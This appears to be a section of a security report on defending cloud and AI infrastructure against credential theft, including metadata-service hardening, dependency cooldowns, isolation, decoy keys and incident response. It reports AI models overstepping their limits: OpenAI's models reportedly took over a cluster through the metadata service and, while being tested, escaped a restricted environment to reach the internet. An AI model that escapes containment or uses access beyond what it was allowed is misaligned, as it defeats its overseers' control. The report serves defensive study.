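In the first version of AWS's instance metadata service, a program gets the server's credentials by requesting a web address. Some flaws let an outsider make a server fetch an address of their choice, so the outsider can get the credentials without running any code on the server. In the second version, IMDSv2, the program must first send a different type of request to get a session token, then include that token in each later request. Most of these flaws let an outsider choose the address but not the type of request, so they can't be used to steal credentials from IMDSv2.

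Malware on the server can send both requests that IMDSv2 requires, just as a legitimate program does. SentinelLABS found that PCPJack fails against IMDSv2. The worm's author had probably written only the older request, and the next version could add the missing step. Cisco Talos recommends IMDSv2 to victims of UAT-10608, but that campaign's script also ran on the victims' servers, so IMDSv2 might protect them only until the attackers updated the script.

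Another setting limits how many network steps the service's reply can take. With a limit of one, the reply reaches the server but not an ordinary container, which has its own network. This would probably have kept the intruder at Hugging Face from getting the node's credentials. trackr.live warns that pods sharing the server's own network can still reach the service, and that some storage software stops working properly without access to the service.

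OpenAI had the same weakness as Hugging Face. According to Willison, OpenAI's models had already used the metadata service and service accounts with too many permissions to take over a cluster in the company's own environment.

### Narrow permissions

Unlike most other controls, narrow permissions keep working after credentials are stolen. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) counts the managed database's address list and the rule that protected the build system among the controls that held at Hugging Face, and neither depended on anyone noticing the attack.

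Encrypting the cluster's stored Secrets would have made no difference. The intruder had permission to read them, and as trackr.live points out, the Kubernetes server decrypts a Secret for anyone with that permission. Encryption protects against someone who steals the disk.

Signing keys need stronger protection because a thief can use one to create any number of tokens. A company can keep the key in a cloud service that signs tokens without releasing it. An intruder who takes over the program that issues tokens could still request signatures, so trackr.live recommends a separate signer that first checks whom each token is for and how long it will last. The reasoning is sound, but no published incident has tested it.

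Permissions are hard to keep narrow because administrators often grant broad rights to get something working and then have no reason to look at them again. For example, the storage driver's right to create pods caused no trouble until July 2026.

### Private networks and fast fixes

Ray clusters, Ollama servers and AI gateways rarely need to accept requests from the whole internet. If they had been on a private network, or behind a proxy that checks each user's identity, the scans that found PoeLLM's and ShadowRay's victims couldn't have reached them. Restricting access this way is probably the cheapest control in the table. But it doesn't stop an intruder who is already inside the network, and PCPJack looks for Docker and Ray on internal networks too. SentinelLABS therefore advises requiring a login even for services that outsiders can't reach.

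A public website cannot be hidden in this way, so it depends on fixes. Google Cloud recommends blocking attacks on a new flaw within 24 hours, using a filter in front of the website that rejects requests resembling the attack, and installing the full fix within 72 hours. The 72-hour target alone would have been too slow for React2Shell, because Google saw criminals installing miners about 48 hours after the flaw became public. The website still needs the full fix after the filter is in place, because filters can miss variants of the attack.

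Almost any patching routine would have stopped React2Keys. However, patching does not invalidate keys that attackers have already copied, and it does not protect software designed to allow open access, as Ray was.

### Pinned packages and waiting periods

Pinning a dependency means naming the exact version to install instead of accepting the newest. Pinning protected users of the official Docker image from the LiteLLM attack in March. lilMONSTER, a security consultancy, writes that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM users had not pinned their version, which is consistent with PyPI's download counts.

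The pin has to identify the file's contents, not just a version label, because attackers can move labels, as they did with Trivy's. Willison reports that PyPI has closed a similar gap by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old. Before that, someone with a stolen publishing key could have added a malicious file to an old, trusted release.

Pinning only the packages that a project names directly can increase its exposure to malicious updates. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated a year of updates on npm. In projects with 498 or more direct and indirect dependencies, pinning the direct ones failed to reduce exposure and could increase it, because of how npm chooses versions of the other packages. About 26% of the GitHub projects in the study were that large. A lock file, which records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency, protects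 an application better, but only until someone generates a new one.

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes a computer ignore any version published in the last few days. The incidents support this strongly:

| Attack | Time until discovery or removal |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Axios | About 3 hours |
| Telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| s1ngularity, an attack on npm packages | About 4 hours |

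A one-day wait would have blocked all four. The Axios and s1ngularity times come from Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026), which calculates that 12 hours would have been enough for those two. Eight of the ten attacks that the security engineer William Woodruff examined lasted less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026).

These figures cover only discovered attacks, and waiting helps only if someone discovers the attack during the wait. The LiteLLM stealer was discovered because a bug made it start endless copies of itself and crash the machine, according to Trend Micro's *your ai stack just handed over your root keys*. Without that bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer than a one-day wait. Datadog expects patient attackers to delay their malware so that it outlasts such waits. If everyone waited, fewer users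 would run into such bugs early, and discovery would depend more on the companies that scan new packages.

In *on dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) doubts that waiting works and points out that it also delays security fixes. A strict seven-day wait on the React2Shell fix would have left a website vulnerable for about five days after the first miners arrived. Exempting urgent security fixes, as GitHub's update tool Dependabot is meant to do, avoids this delay, but someone then has to decide quickly whether an update really is a fix.

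*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects and found that only 135, or about 9%, had adopted Dependabot's waiting period within ten months of its release. Most of those that kept it chose seven days. The study did not measure whether the waiting period prevented any attacks.

### Isolating work on strangers' files

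Hugging Face's workers had to open datasets that anyone could upload, yet they ran in a production cluster and held a permanent database password. It would be safer to run such a worker in its own cloud account, with access to one dataset at a time and no permanent password, and to destroy the worker afterwards. The two flaws would then have exposed little more than the attacker's own upload.

A container alone is a weak barrier against these attacks. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* notes that flaws in the shared Linux kernel let programs escape from containers. Virtual machines have separate kernels, so an intruder would need a different and usually rarer kind of flaw. Sharma and Sedai add that containers on GPU servers often run with extensive rights over the host because the hardware requires it. An intruder in such a container may be able to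 escape without exploiting a flaw.

Isolation can also fail through any connection that remains. OpenAI was testing its models in a restricted environment that still let them reach a server supplying software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to get to the internet.

### Noticing a stolen credential

Owners often learn of LLMjacking from the bill, although there are earlier signs. A company can set an alert for a burst of invalid requests, like those the attackers Brucato described used to test a key. If its own use is steady, it can also set one for the first use of a new model or region. Blocking unused regions is better still. A company that needs only one of the four regions in Brucato's calculation would cut its maximum loss by three quarters.

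Automated alerts can also stop while an intruder is still active. According to trackr.live, AWS's detection service warns when someone uses a server's credentials from outside AWS, but if this continues, it may classify the activity as normal and stop warning. A company should therefore investigate the first alert and not assume the intrusion has ended because the alerts have stopped.

On Linux servers, runtime monitoring records what programs do at the kernel level. The kernel handles every request to open a file, start a program or connect to a network. Because this monitoring records behaviour, it can catch malware such as NadMesh, whose file changes with every build. Elastic suggests watching for a few outcomes, such as a data-processing worker starting a command shell, or a program collecting credentials and then contacting an unfamiliar address.

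Much of what malware does looks normal on an AI server. Sharma and Sedai write that programs in AI clusters install packages thousands of times a day, so security teams learned to ignore the installs, and that a malicious request to the metadata service looks the same as a legitimate one. Elastic matched its rules to the Hugging Face attack and replayed the attack with invented data. This shows that the rules fit a known case, but not that they would have caught the attack at the time. Better sensors would not have helped Hugging Face either, because its alert never reached the engineer on duty.

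### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, or honeytoken, is a key that looks real but has no legitimate use. Its owner leaves it in a .env file or credentials folder, and any attempt to use it is almost certainly an attack. *PHANTOM* (2026) points out that a decoy raises an alarm even if nobody noticed the break-in.

Decoys suit the current attacks well because thieves now test stolen keys automatically. Real thieves fell for the decoys that hrbrmstr and Amazon observed, but those cases don't show how often a decoy warns an ordinary company in time.

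The closest thing to a controlled test is an experiment from another field, described in *WiP* (2024), a paper on layered deception. Students played bankers who could earn more by diverting loan requests to a private lender. When 20% of the requests were fake, the researchers detected all the diverted loans. Those students resemble a thief who tests every key, but not a careful one. *PHANTOM* warns that attackers can recognise decoys made from a generic template and skip them. Decoy documents that send a signal when opened may also fail to do so if the thief reads them offline.

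### Why a spending cap does not protect data

A hard spending cap makes the provider refuse requests once the account has spent a set amount. It would have limited Jet Night's bill of nearly $1 million to the amount the victim had chosen. An alert is much weaker, because the thief can keep spending until someone acts on it. Only a separate account should be able to change the cap, so that a thief with a privileged account cannot remove it.

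Data theft usually costs too little to trigger a spending cap. If a cloud provider charges nine cents a gigabyte for outgoing data, copying the 750 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example adds about $68 to the bill. Reading a customer database or a page of passwords costs almost nothing. Slowing a large theft requires a limit on how much data can leave, such as the egress limits developers can put around model weights.

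A cap also gives the thief a way to cause an outage. Once stolen keys have used up the allowance, the provider refuses the owner's requests as well. Separate caps for each project limit the damage to one project.

### Isolate first, then revoke and replace

Changing passwords on an infected computer fails because the malware can copy the new ones as the owner types or saves them. The RAGFlow intruder had prepared for exactly this, and stolen session tokens may keep working anyway. A safer order is:

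1. Disconnect the machine from the network, but keep it for investigators.
2. From a clean machine, revoke every credential the infected one could reach, and end all open sessions.
3. Rebuild the infected machine, and remove any accounts, SSH keys or scheduled tasks the intruder added elsewhere.
4. Issue new credentials, and put them only on clean machines.
5. Check the logs for what the thief did with the old ones.

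The first two steps should take minutes, because a company that investigates before taking them will often be too late to stop attackers as fast as those in Elastic's infostealer cases.

Published advice does not always separate revoking old secrets from issuing new ones. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to replace all secrets and then inspect the machine for the malicious file. Anyone who put the new secrets on that machine before cleaning it risked having them stolen through the backdoor. Hugging Face lists its steps in a safer order, removing the intruder and rebuilding the servers before issuing new credentials.

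Some secrets still work after the first round of replacements, as SSH keys often do when a company changes only its application passwords. Replacing a signing key takes time to work, because each server may keep the old public key and accept forged tokens until it fetches the new list of keys.

### What the defences cost

Waiting periods delay new features and ordinary bug fixes, and separate build steps take work to set up and maintain. None of the studies or incident reports includes an estimate of the total burden, so the case for accepting it depends on comparing it with the damage from known attacks.

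Replacing credentials can cause outages, because a forgotten program may still depend on the old key and stop working when someone revokes it. To avoid this, companies often let the old and new keys both work for a while, but the thief's copy also works during that time. OpenAI accepted a similar risk when it delayed revoking its Mac certificate. Short-lived credentials are easier to replace in an emergency because programs already fetch new ones regularly.

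Many controls also make a company more dependent on its suppliers. If a cloud service holds the signing key, every new login token requires a request to that service, and an outage can lock out all users. A vault gathers many keys in one place, as do the AI gateways that attackers already look for, so a flaw in the vault could expose all of its keys. A vault also takes work to set up correctly. In the test by Kenney and colleagues, one of the two connections kept its key safe but didn't work, because the vault sent the key in a form that the other service did not accept.
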